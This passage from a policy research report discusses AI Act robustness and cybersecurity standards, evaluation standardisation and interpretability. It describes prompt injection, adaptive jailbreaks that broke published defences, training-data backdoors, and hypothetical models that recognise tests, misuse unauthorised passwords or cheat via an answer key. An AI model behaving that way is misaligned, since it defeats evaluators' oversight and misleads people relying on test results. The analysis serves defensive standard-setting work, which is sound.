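For general-purpose models, the assurance case is the easiest part to copy, since a developer can set out claims and evidence about any system. The hard part is justifying the limit in the top row of the table. PAS 8800 could rely on ISO 26262 and SOTIF for that, because they already covered hazard analysis for the whole vehicle. A standard for general-purpose models has no equivalent to build on, so it would have to cover hazard analysis too.

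## What research gaps did the European drafts on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity expose?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life cycle. The article then sets more specific duties:

- Providers have to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind the figure, in the instructions for use.
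- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it, in its surroundings or from the people and other systems it interacts with.
- If the system keeps learning after release, the provider has to limit the risk that its own biased outputs become the input for later decisions.
- The system must withstand outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. The Act names five: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

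None of these duties sets a numerical threshold. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) read this as acknowledging that adequate benchmarks and methods don't exist yet.

### Where the drafts stand

At the end of January 2026, JTC 21's working group reviewed the last requests to reconsider prEN 18229-2, which was then the joint draft on accuracy and robustness. In February, ETUC expected the draft to go to the Commission at about that time. Public records show no enquiry on that version before its number was reassigned to the draft on transparency.

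Accuracy is now Part 4 of the same series and robustness is Part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* project page lists a start date of 4 August 2026 for both. The split matches the European Commission's request, since the Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness as separate areas.

The old part number for robustness can still mislead people. The German catalogue entry for Part 2, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), keeps the title "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency. AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, tells readers of its robustness guide to watch prEN 18229-2. A researcher who wants to comment on robustness needs Part 5.

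| Document | Subject | Latest recorded status | Enquiry result |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project opened in August 2026 | No enquiry recorded |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project opened in August 2026 | No enquiry recorded |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 | None published |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness tests for neural networks | Published in 2021 | Not needed for a technical report |
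| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for neural networks | Published in 2023 | Approved |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods for neural networks | Ballot open until 27 April 2026 | None published |
| prEN 18281 | Metrics for computer vision | Open for comment in spring 2026 | None published |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Metrics for language processing | Committee draft approved with comments | Not yet at enquiry in February 2026 |

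The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the closest existing text on robustness, but it leaves most of Article 15 open. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), surveys methods. Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard, which overstates the force of a technical report. According to ETUC, Part 3 covers how to select and apply statistical methods. ISO/IEC says these methods explore a wide range of possible inputs and can reinforce any other robustness assessment. Someone still has to decide which inputs matter. Portail Qualité's July list shows the series as published, but it is unclear whether that includes Part 3.

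### The cybersecurity draft, before and after the rewrite

After the Commission's critical review in late 2025, the team rewriting the cybersecurity draft aimed to finish before Christmas and resolve comments by the end of January, but the draft did not go to enquiry until May.

Neither JTC 21 nor the Commission has published the list of improvements the Commission asked for, so outsiders can't say exactly what it thought was missing. The Commission had reviewed all the AI Act drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope. The rewritten text, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is at least partly public, and its table of contents shows which topics the drafters had a lot to write about.

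Under the draft, a provider works through the system's circumstances, its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. The draft then sets out measures against each of the five weaknesses named in Article 15, sorted by the Act's verbs (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control). This part fills about 11 pages. Threats specific to generative models take up a page at most, and the measures against them are not sorted this way, although these threats include the attacks that most concern developers of language models.

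The draft covers testing in a little over three pages. The provider has to identify relevant attacks, design tests and state how much the assumed attacker knows about the system. The subclause on acceptance criteria shares a single page with three others, which leaves little room to set pass marks for each kind of attack and system. The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate, and the Commission will presumably check whether such a short passage provides them.

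Two other choices in the draft leave gaps that research could fill. The draft has no normative references, so it doesn't make any outside test method compulsory, including those in the 24029 series. It also lets a provider replace a technique that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another measure and justify the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences mature at different speeds, but an assessor can challenge the justification only with independent evidence of each defence's benefits and drawbacks. There is little such evidence for many defences against attacks on AI.

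A poor enquiry result would delay the standard but might not stop it. ETUC reports that the quality management draft failed to get the required approval at its own enquiry and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC still adopted it six months later as EN 18286.

### Does ETSI fill the gap?

ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, is the third of the EU's recognised standards organisations and has a technical committee on securing AI. A 2024 list from Portail Qualité includes ETSI's report on strategies for mitigating attacks and a specification for AI computing platforms. In 2025 ETSI added TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, such as tracking assets, securing the supply chain and testing before release, organised by stage of the life cycle.

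JTC 21 could borrow from these documents, but they mostly describe good practice and don't specify how much resistance to an attack is enough. The Commission also addressed its AI Act standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, so an ETSI text doesn't by itself give a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

ETSI's other work may help more with ordinary security. In August 2026 it began the approval process for 17 standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products, as Poireault (2026) reports in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*. JTC 21's draft leaves conventional cybersecurity out of scope, so the two sets of standards could complement each other. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats a high-risk AI product that meets the Act's requirements as compliant with the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15.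 But the manufacturer's declaration must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 demands, which requires the AI tests that are still missing.

### Robustness of what, and to what?

Tamponi and colleagues show that performance means different things in different uses by comparing a video filter for children with a camera system that detects shoplifters. The two can use similar technology but need opposite kinds of performance. The filter should let through only harmless videos, even if it also blocks many that would have been fine. The shop may prefer a system that catches nearly every thief and raises some false alarms. If poor lighting makes both systems less likely to flag anything, the shop's system misses thieves and the children's filter lets harmful videos through.

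They therefore object to treating robustness as a fixed property of a system. A provider first has to state which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and then which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). Three things determine the relevant changes:

- *Use case.* A medical scanner may have to cope with different patient sizes and radiation doses. Deliberate attacks matter a great deal for a driverless car and perhaps not at all for an epidemiologist's forecast.
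- *Data.* Testers can add blur or simulated weather to images. For text they need typos, word substitutions or changes of style.
- *Model.* Design choices have side effects. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, can improve accuracy and, in some models, make attacks easier.

Legal and technical vocabularies also divide the subject differently. Researchers usually distinguish *natural* robustness, which concerns changes that occur on their own, from *adversarial* robustness, which concerns changes designed to cause an error. Article 15 places adversarial robustness largely under cybersecurity, which a different working group covers in a separate draft. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) sets out to connect the two vocabularies. The boundary can matter in practice. For example, a sticker on a road sign may be vandalism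 or an attack, and a self-driving car has to handle it either way.

Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in layers. For the chest X-ray system, their structure might look like this:

| Layer | What it would contain | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal standard | Shared terms and principles | The provider states which performance must stay stable and against which changes. |
| Standard for one field | The field's risks, matched to stages of the life cycle | Medical imaging systems face changes of scanner, dose and patient mix. |
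| Repository that people keep updating | Benchmarks, methods, and lessons from sandboxes, where firms try out systems under a regulator's supervision | A hospital adds images from a new type of scanner. |

Providers could themselves propose informative methods for the repository. The proposal resembles Bisconti and Galisai's combination of horizontal tests and sectoral profiles, but the repository is new. It addresses the problem that a benchmark can become obsolete long before a committee revises a standard.

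It would also have weaknesses. Providers could ignore its informative methods. If a harmonised standard made the repository compulsory, its contents could change after the Commission had assessed the text, so the Commission would be giving legal effect to material it hadn't seen. Providers might also contribute methods that flatter their own products. Like PAS 8800 for cars, the second layer may contain no thresholds.

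*Lost in Vagueness* argues from concepts and examples, and nobody has yet shown that layered guidance makes assessments more consistent. A fairly cheap experiment could test this by giving 20 assessors the same technical file. Half would use only a horizontal standard, and the other half would also use the medical layer. Researchers would then compare how often the assessors in each group agree with one another.

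JTC 21 seems to have moved away from tailoring requirements to particular domains, at least in its published scopes. The old accuracy and robustness draft was meant to include "a method to contextualize" its requirements for particular domains and applications, according to the Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025). The scope of the new accuracy draft, given in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, mentions no such method and describes the text as not specific to any sector.

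### An exact guarantee that leaves the legal question open

A method can be precise enough for a standard and still not establish compliance. One example is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019.

Suppose the chest X-ray system receives an image. It makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel in each copy and has a neural network classify them all. The system's answer is whichever class comes up most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and *p* is the probability that the network gives the top answer on a noisy copy. The system then provably gives the same answer for every image within this distance of the original:

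*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. To measure the distance between two images, the tester squares the change in each pixel, adds the squares and takes the square root.

The formula works because an attacker who shifts the image by a distance *d* also shifts all its noisy copies by *d*. In the worst case, this lowers the top answer's probability to Φ(1.28 − *d*/σ). A shift of 0.3 leaves that probability at 75% or more. The shift must reach 0.64 before the probability can fall to 50%, where another answer could win.

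In practice the provider has to estimate *p*. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same answer, the lower 95% confidence bound is about 88.3%, and the certified radius shrinks to just under 0.6. A committee could turn all this into a clause:

> The provider shall show, by the method in Annex C, that the system gives the correct answer throughout a radius of 0.5 for at least 80% of the images in the test set.

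An assessor could check that without using judgement. Yet a tiny change in brightness can fall outside the guarantee. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, making every pixel one step brighter moves the image a distance of 224/255, or 0.88. No radiologist would notice, and the system would most likely still work, but the certificate of 0.64 doesn't cover the change. It does cover changing a single pixel by 0.6, more than half its range.

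Article 15 asks for an appropriate level of robustness, but no one has shown that a radius of 0.5 rather than 0.1 or 5 means fewer missed diagnoses. The guarantee also applies to one image at a time. Images from a new hospital, with different scanners and patients, aren't slightly altered versions of the test images, so the guarantees for the test set don't cover them. The system can compute a certificate for each new image, but the certificate only guarantees that nearby images get the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

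Text is harder still, because words have no natural scale on which to add a little noise. Researchers can convert text into lists of numbers and measure the distance between them, but that distance may be small when adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning and large when a paraphrase preserves it.

In indirect *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read later, such as a web page or a job application. The cybersecurity draft defines prompt injection separately from an *adversarial example*, which by the draft's definition contains a "small perturbation". Injected text can be as long as the attacker likes, so it isn't confined to any radius around the original document.

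Researchers have been extending guarantees to more realistic changes. In 2021 Linyi Li and colleagues adapted smoothing to image changes such as rotation, blur and brightness, which would cover the one-step example. For text classification, Tamponi and colleagues cite work by La Malfa and others on calculating how far word substitutions can go before the classification changes.

In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a method for detecting harmful requests disguised by text added at the end. It deletes tokens (words or parts of words) from the end of the prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens, one of the first 20 shortened versions is the original request, so the filter catches the attack whenever it would have caught the original request. The guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker paraphrases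 the request instead, or if the filter misses the original request.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers from Google and ETH Zurich, limits the damage from prompt injection instead of trying to detect it. One language model plans the actions from the user's request before the system reads any untrusted material. A second model reads that material but can't use tools, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a bank transfer to the plan, though it can still make a summary of the email false. A committee could require this separation and check it by inspection, but that would be a design requirement rather than a performance requirement.

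### Six questions and the studies that could answer them

One open question is which metrics predict failures in use. The 24029 overview lists several for classification alone. Researchers could take 20 X-ray systems in use at hospitals, score them with each candidate metric on the same images and count missed diagnoses over the following year. If a metric ranked the systems in roughly the same order as their real failures, assessors would have a reason to reject one that gives higher scores but predicts failures less well. With only 20 systems, a rank correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, so the study would need many competing suppliers to cooperate.

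*What level of performance is good enough for a given use?* Suppose 500 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have the disease. Raising the share of cases the system finds from 90% to 95% would reduce the number it misses from 50 to 25, but would probably cause more false alarms. A useful study would follow the missed patients to see how many a radiologist finds anyway, how much later, and what harm the delay does. It would also test radiologists on the same degraded images to provide a human baseline. A committee could use the results to estimate the harm at each possible threshold, but deciding how many missed patients are acceptable would still be partly a moral and political choice.

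*How different can a new environment be before the old test result stops applying?* Researchers could test a system on data from 20 hospitals, then measure its performance at ten others whose data the developers never saw. They would check whether a simple measurement that doesn't require a diagnosis for every new patient, such as how far the new images differ statistically from the old ones, predicts the drop in performance. If it does, a standard could require providers to retest whenever that measurement passes a stated limit.

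*When should a provider retest a system that keeps learning?* A hiring tool that learns from its employer's decisions gets no data on whether the applicants it rejected would have done well, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. A study could compare a frozen copy of the tool with one that keeps learning. To test both fairly, the employer would also interview a small random share of applicants regardless of their scores. Choosing hospital patients for treatment at random would be unethical, so in hospitals a second doctor could review a random sample of cases instead.

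Frequent updates also make it more likely that an unacceptable version will eventually pass its test by luck. If each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing, and a provider tests a new one every week, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 93%. A standard for such systems needs a rule for repeated testing as well as a pass mark, and drug trials with interim analyses offer a well-developed model.

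Researchers don't yet know whether resistance to known attacks on a language model predicts resistance to new ones, and the evidence so far is discouraging. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting its attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of them. A study for a standards committee would freeze a set of systems and attack them with a published test set, with expert teams who have a fixed number of hours to adapt, and with whatever attacks other people publish in the next six months. If the expert teams' results predict the later attacks and the test set's results don't, the standard should specify the attackers' skill, knowledge and time rather than a list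 of prompts. Several teams would have to attack the same systems independently, because skill may vary even more between teams than between laboratories.

*How do errors spread through a system made of several components?* A recruitment system might use one model to extract text from a CV, another to summarise it and a third to rank the candidates, each working correctly 95% of the time. If any error spoils the result and the errors are independent, the whole system works 86% of the time. Depending on how much the errors overlap, the figure could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. It could be higher still if later components repair earlier mistakes.

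Researchers can measure this by inserting known errors at the first stage and counting how many change the final ranking. They might find that a missing date rarely matters but an invented qualification nearly always does. Repeating the experiment with components from different suppliers would show when a provider can safely combine separate test results instead of testing the whole system. This is likely to matter to the many providers of high-risk systems who build on a general-purpose model that another company trained and can change.

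## Which evaluation research has entered standards, and which has not?

An *evaluation* tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A *benchmark* gives every model the same set of questions and scores the answers. In *red teaming*, people or other models improvise attacks to find weaknesses. *Dangerous-capability tests* measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by planning a cyberattack. *Propensity tests* measure how readily a model misbehaves when it gets the chance.

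SC 42 has published general rules for testing AI and is drafting rules for benchmarks and red teaming. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities have only voluntary guidance, most of it still in draft, and evaluations of propensity have almost no guidance.

### MLCommons and its safety benchmark

The best-documented attempt to get a benchmark into international standards comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium with more than 125 member organisations. Its AILuminate benchmark tests whether a language model responds safely to prompts that invite harm. The first version has 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories, according to MLCommons (2026). The consortium keeps the prompts private, holds replacements in reserve and runs the test itself.

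A group of fine-tuned safety models checks the responses against written guidelines. MLCommons then sets the grade by comparing the number of violations with the numbers for several "reference models", which are among the best small open models. An unchanged chatbot could therefore get a worse grade if the reference models improve, and no grade corresponds to a known amount of harm.

The automatic graders are a weak point. MLCommons cites a 2026 analysis by Messing in which disagreement between graders over individual items caused 44% to 61% of the variance in safety scores. MLCommons plans to send the hardest cases to human reviewers.

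SC 42 lists the MLCommons Association as a non-voting category A liaison. In late 2025 MLCommons reported that two documents in SC 42's AI testing series cited its benchmarks as examples of standardised methods. One, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, is a technical specification that applies an existing software testing series to AI, and ISO/IEC (2025) published it that November. The other, ISO/IEC 42119-3, covers verification and validation. Citing a benchmark as an example doesn't require anyone to run it, so a provider can follow both documents without using MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark.

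### What ISO/IEC 42119-8 leaves open

MLCommons is also contributing to ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, on testing generative AI systems that take and produce text. Singapore proposed this specification, which builds on the country's own testing tools, according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The ballot on the proposal closed in June 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* gives 12 September as the project's start date. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed the project at the first step after approval, with a working group draft.

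According to the ISO/IEC proposal, the standard will be a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that leaves out details such as a minimum number of prompts. The committee is therefore standardising rules for building and running tests rather than any particular test. The proposal names two testing tools, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, but not AILuminate. MLCommons says it is helping to work out how benchmarks can stay relevant as models improve. Because the drafts are confidential, outsiders can't tell which of MLCommons' suggestions the working group has accepted.

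MLCommons sees this as a sensible division of labour, in which ISO sets objectives by consensus and benchmark organisations translate them into metrics they can update quickly. The argument is reasonable, since a list of prompts would be out of date before most committees could publish it. But MLCommons also has an interest in the arrangement. In February 2026 it announced an assurance programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, that will offer benchmark testing as a service and a risk label for the results (MLCommons, 2026). Developers will be able to take practice tests while they tune their models, so a model could be tuned to do well on AILuminate's style of prompt even without exposure to the official prompts.

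Leaving out the numbers can hide large differences in how thoroughly systems were tested. Suppose two companies test chatbots that advise patients. One uses 200 independent prompts and the other 20,000, and neither sees a harmful answer. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1.5% for the first company and about 0.015% for the second. Both could satisfy a specification that asks only for adequate coverage. A committee that doesn't want to set a minimum number of prompts could still require each company to report the upper confidence bound, so that buyers would see the difference.

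SC 42 has been cautious about benchmarks elsewhere too. A separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 42106, examines whether benchmarks could be graded by a system's complexity and context of use. The scope in its 2024 committee draft covers only an overview and a feasibility study.

### Red teaming has two drafts

SC 42 is writing a separate specification on red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7. The scope published by ISO/IEC includes definitions, attack vectors and methods for planning and carrying out exercises on any type of AI system. The project began in April 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026.

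Part 8 also covers red teaming, but only with attacks made through prompts. It excludes data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs. Its drafters chose this scope because governments and companies mostly red-team with prompts today. A backdoor planted through a language model's training data could therefore go undetected, even after a careful Part 8 assessment, unless the provider also used Part 7 or a cybersecurity standard.

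The success of red teaming depends heavily on the attackers' skill, so it suits a process requirement better than a pass mark. An assessor can check who the attackers were, how many hours they had, what access they got and what the provider did about their findings. The name is also a problem because, as NIST notes in its testing outline, some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with each other and with the term's meaning in other fields.

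### Dangerous capabilities and propensity

NIST's guidance on dangerous capabilities is in its AI 800 series. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), updated in January 2025, offers the second draft of AI 800-1, which covers how developers can manage the risk of people misusing their models. The November 2026 draft on evaluating uplift directly addresses testing.

The government institutes that test frontier models have agreed on best practices for only part of their work. In July 2026 their network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers existing tests that software can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. It excludes red teaming, tests of AI agents, expert assessments, propensity tests, uplift studies and the interpretation of results.

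The network expects it may cover these areas later. Members discussed unsolved problems in evaluating agents when they met in Seoul that month, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Researchers are also sending findings to the people who write the guidance. For example, a group used Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) to submit its work on agent reliability.

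An appendix to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. External validity means that test results also hold in real use. This requirement is useful, but nobody has standardised a way to show that a propensity test meets it.

| Kind of evaluation | Published by ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC drafts | Voluntary guidance |
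|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | General testing rules, with MLCommons benchmarks as examples | 42119-8 | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) and 800-3; the network's document |
| Red teaming | No dedicated document | 42119-7; prompt-based attacks in 42119-8 | Guides from individual institutes, such as Japan's |
| Dangerous capabilities | No dedicated document | No public project | NIST AI 800-1 and the uplift guidance, both drafts |
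| Propensity | No dedicated document | No public project | Outside the scope of the network's document |

### NIST's framework and its statistics

NIST's outline for a standard on testing explains part of this pattern. It treats testing as only one way to evaluate a system. A test needs a measurable characteristic and a repeatable procedure, whereas other evaluations can use interviews or expert judgement. NIST warns that some heavily debated goals, including some about ethical behaviour, may never be possible to evaluate fully with any of these methods. It also notes that narrowing a concept usually makes the measurement more reliable, but the result then covers less of what people wanted to know.

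The planned standard would help an organisation choose objectives, decide which of them it can test, and report what it couldn't measure. One of NIST's examples is a company that wants to know whether its AI system is secure but examines only the model. The company could get repeatable results and still miss a vulnerability in the surrounding infrastructure.

The AI 800 series is more specific. AI 800-2, the January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, covers choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test and reporting the results. NIST wrote it for developers, buyers and outside evaluators, and expects to publish guidelines on other types of evaluation. AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, followed in February. It explains that a single accuracy figure can describe either *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in the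 test, or *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions the test is supposed to represent.

The confidence interval for generalized accuracy can be much wider than the one for benchmark accuracy. Suppose a model takes a 200-question test ten times. It always gets 140 questions right and 40 wrong, and it gets the other 20 right half the time, so its accuracy is 75%. Its benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because of those 20 questions, and the 95% interval is about 0.7 points either way. The interval for generalized accuracy also has to account for the choice of questions, because another 200 might have been easier or harder, and it is about 5.6 points either way. Adding questions would narrow this wider interval, but adding runs would barely change it.

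A model that scores 78% on the same test is clearly better at those 200 questions, but the two intervals for generalized accuracy overlap heavily. A standard with a pass mark therefore has to specify whether the mark applies to accuracy on the test questions or to generalized accuracy. Otherwise, a provider could report the narrower interval for the test questions and let readers apply it to other questions.

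NIST proposes *generalized linear mixed models*, a statistical technique that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. In tests on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, the technique often gave narrower intervals than the usual methods, but it depends on more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. On a test of graduate-level science, the difficulty question writers assigned to each question was only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from the models' answers. A committee that asked experts to sort a safety test into easy and hard items might have the same problem.

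### How published tests stop working

A standard should let any competent laboratory repeat a test, and publishing the questions is the easiest way to allow this. People then copy the questions into papers, code repositories and forums, developers collect those pages as training data, and the next model learns some of the answers. Suppose a model would score 70% on a 1,000-question test it had never seen, but has memorised 300 of the answers. If it solves 70% of the other 700 questions, it scores 79% and passes a test with a pass mark of 75%. This can happen even if the developer forbids training on test data, because it is hard to find every copy in a large training dataset.

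Few benchmarks last long. BenchRisk, a framework that MLCommons cites and describes as independent, rated 26 AI benchmarks on how well they would hold up over time. The median score was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate scored 75.

Keeping the questions secret slows the leak. MLCommons plans to replace prompts when the data show they no longer distinguish between models, using methods from school and medical examinations to keep the difficulty steady. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data they can't have seen, starting with models that process images and text. But if only one organisation holds the questions, no other laboratory can fully check its results. A committee could standardise how such an organisation operates, including who sees the prompts, when it replaces them and how it shows that a new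 set is as hard as the old one. Research on those procedures would stay useful much longer than any single set of prompts.

### The same model, very different scores

Scores also depend on *elicitation*, the tester's effort to get the best performance out of a model. In a hypothetical test of dangerous chemistry knowledge, a model refuses 60% of the questions and answers 90% of the rest correctly, so it scores 36%. A second laboratory tests a version without the refusal training, which scores 90%. The first laboratory mostly measured the model's refusals, which a skilled attacker might get around.

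If a standard left elicitation to the provider, a company that wanted a low score on a dangerous-capability test would have a reason not to try hard. Fixing the prompts would only partly solve this, because a prompt that suits one model can work badly with another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way but vary the prompts when testing what a model can do. They should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. A committee could turn that into a process requirement fairly easily, and add a minimum number of hours or a list of tools.

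The number of attempts also affects the score. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 easy questions five times and gives 485 correct answers out of 500, for a score of 97%. If a question counts only when the model gets it right all five times, the score is 88%, because the 15 mistakes are spread over 12 questions.

The model answered every question correctly at least once, so it can reach 100% with enough attempts. If it had failed on the same three questions every time, both scores would be 97%. A single average shows neither the 100% ceiling nor the 88% floor. The ceiling matters for a dangerous capability, since an attacker can keep trying until something works, while the floor matters for a medical assistant because each patient may ask only once. A standard that required "accuracy" without a rule on repeated attempts would let the provider choose whichever figure looked best.

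### When a model suspects a test

A propensity test works only if the model behaves as it would in real use. In a hypothetical case, a developer puts two versions of a model in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and counts how often each uses passwords it wasn't given. The old version does so in 30% of scenarios and the new one in 3%. But the new version also writes far more often in its reasoning that the scenario looks like a test.

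Some or all of that improvement may be real, since a model can suspect it is being tested and still act as it always would. But the figures alone don't show how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests, and real models do sometimes say during a test that they suspect they are being tested.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a result that looks strong could be much weaker. Suppose a model behaves well in all 3,000 independent trials. The 3/*n* rule puts its failure rate below 0.1%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the trials, only the other 120 are good evidence about real use, and the bound rises to 2.5%, which is 25 times higher. Even that bound assumes that the model always voices its suspicions and that the 120 trials resemble ordinary work.

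A standard could require providers to report how often a model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and its results in the remaining trials. Researchers would first have to show that different laboratories can detect this recognition consistently. They would also have to compare test results with behaviour in real deployments, which mostly requires data that only developers have.

Models can also subvert a test without behaving any better or worse than usual. NIST uses "cheating" to describe when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. For example, a coding agent that finds the answer key in a folder gets full marks for a skill it may not have. This problem is easier for a standards committee to address, because evaluators can search the logs for cheating and close the gap.

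### Perplexity, a precise measure that may miss the point

Late in 2026 two companies argued over a measure that avoids many of these problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by *perplexity* and use it to inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits based partly on this measure, and cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

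Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of training. The tester gives the model a text it has never seen and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each *token*, or word fragment, that actually came next. Over *N* tokens:

*loss* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

*perplexity* = *e*^loss

The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own unpublished code fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This means the models' typical probability for the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to about 47%.

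Loss is close to an ideal measurement for a standards committee. It requires no prompts or grader, the model cannot refuse, and anyone who repeats the calculation with the same model and text should get almost exactly the same number. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

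Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects to basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, when models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The Rupture Brief, using Kaplan's figures, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, so a limit on loss would not have distinguished between them.

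Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company that reached the limit could stop pretraining and put its computing power into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so one with messier code would report a higher loss for an equally capable model and appear further from the limit.

The second problem has a technical solution. An outside body could hold one secret text for companies to test their models on. Companies would measure loss per character, because their models divide text into tokens differently. That would make the results reproducible between companies, but it wouldn't make loss a valid measure of what a finished model can do.

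Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as frontier capability, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies under a cap would also have more reason to improve the later stages of training, so progress at a fixed perplexity may be faster than the past rate suggests.

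Perplexity could still be one measure among several. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it a good candidate for that role, and Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements. At least one of those would have to test the model after reinforcement learning. The score on that test would again depend on the prompts, on what has leaked into the training data and on whether the model recognises the test.

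## Can interpretability and other immature alignment methods enter consensus standards?

A field is *pre-paradigmatic* when its researchers haven't agreed on the main problems or what would count as solving them. Much of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is still at that stage. A standards committee can settle a dispute over how to measure something, but it will struggle if the experts disagree about what they are measuring.

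Interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, is an example of an immature method. In 2023 a peer-reviewed study explained how small neural networks learn a type of algebra. A 2024 study of the same behaviour gave a conflicting explanation. A third study then found that the two explanations were both partly correct, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that the field needs common rules for checking experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers also haven't settled whether a behaviour has one correct explanation or several equally valid ones.

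### Explaining a decision and finding its cause

Suppose a hiring tool rejects an applicant. The employer might tell the applicant that the application lacks a required certificate. An engineer who examines the model might find that it gave a low score because the graduation year suggested the applicant was older. The first explanation may help the applicant decide what to do next, but only the second reveals the age discrimination.

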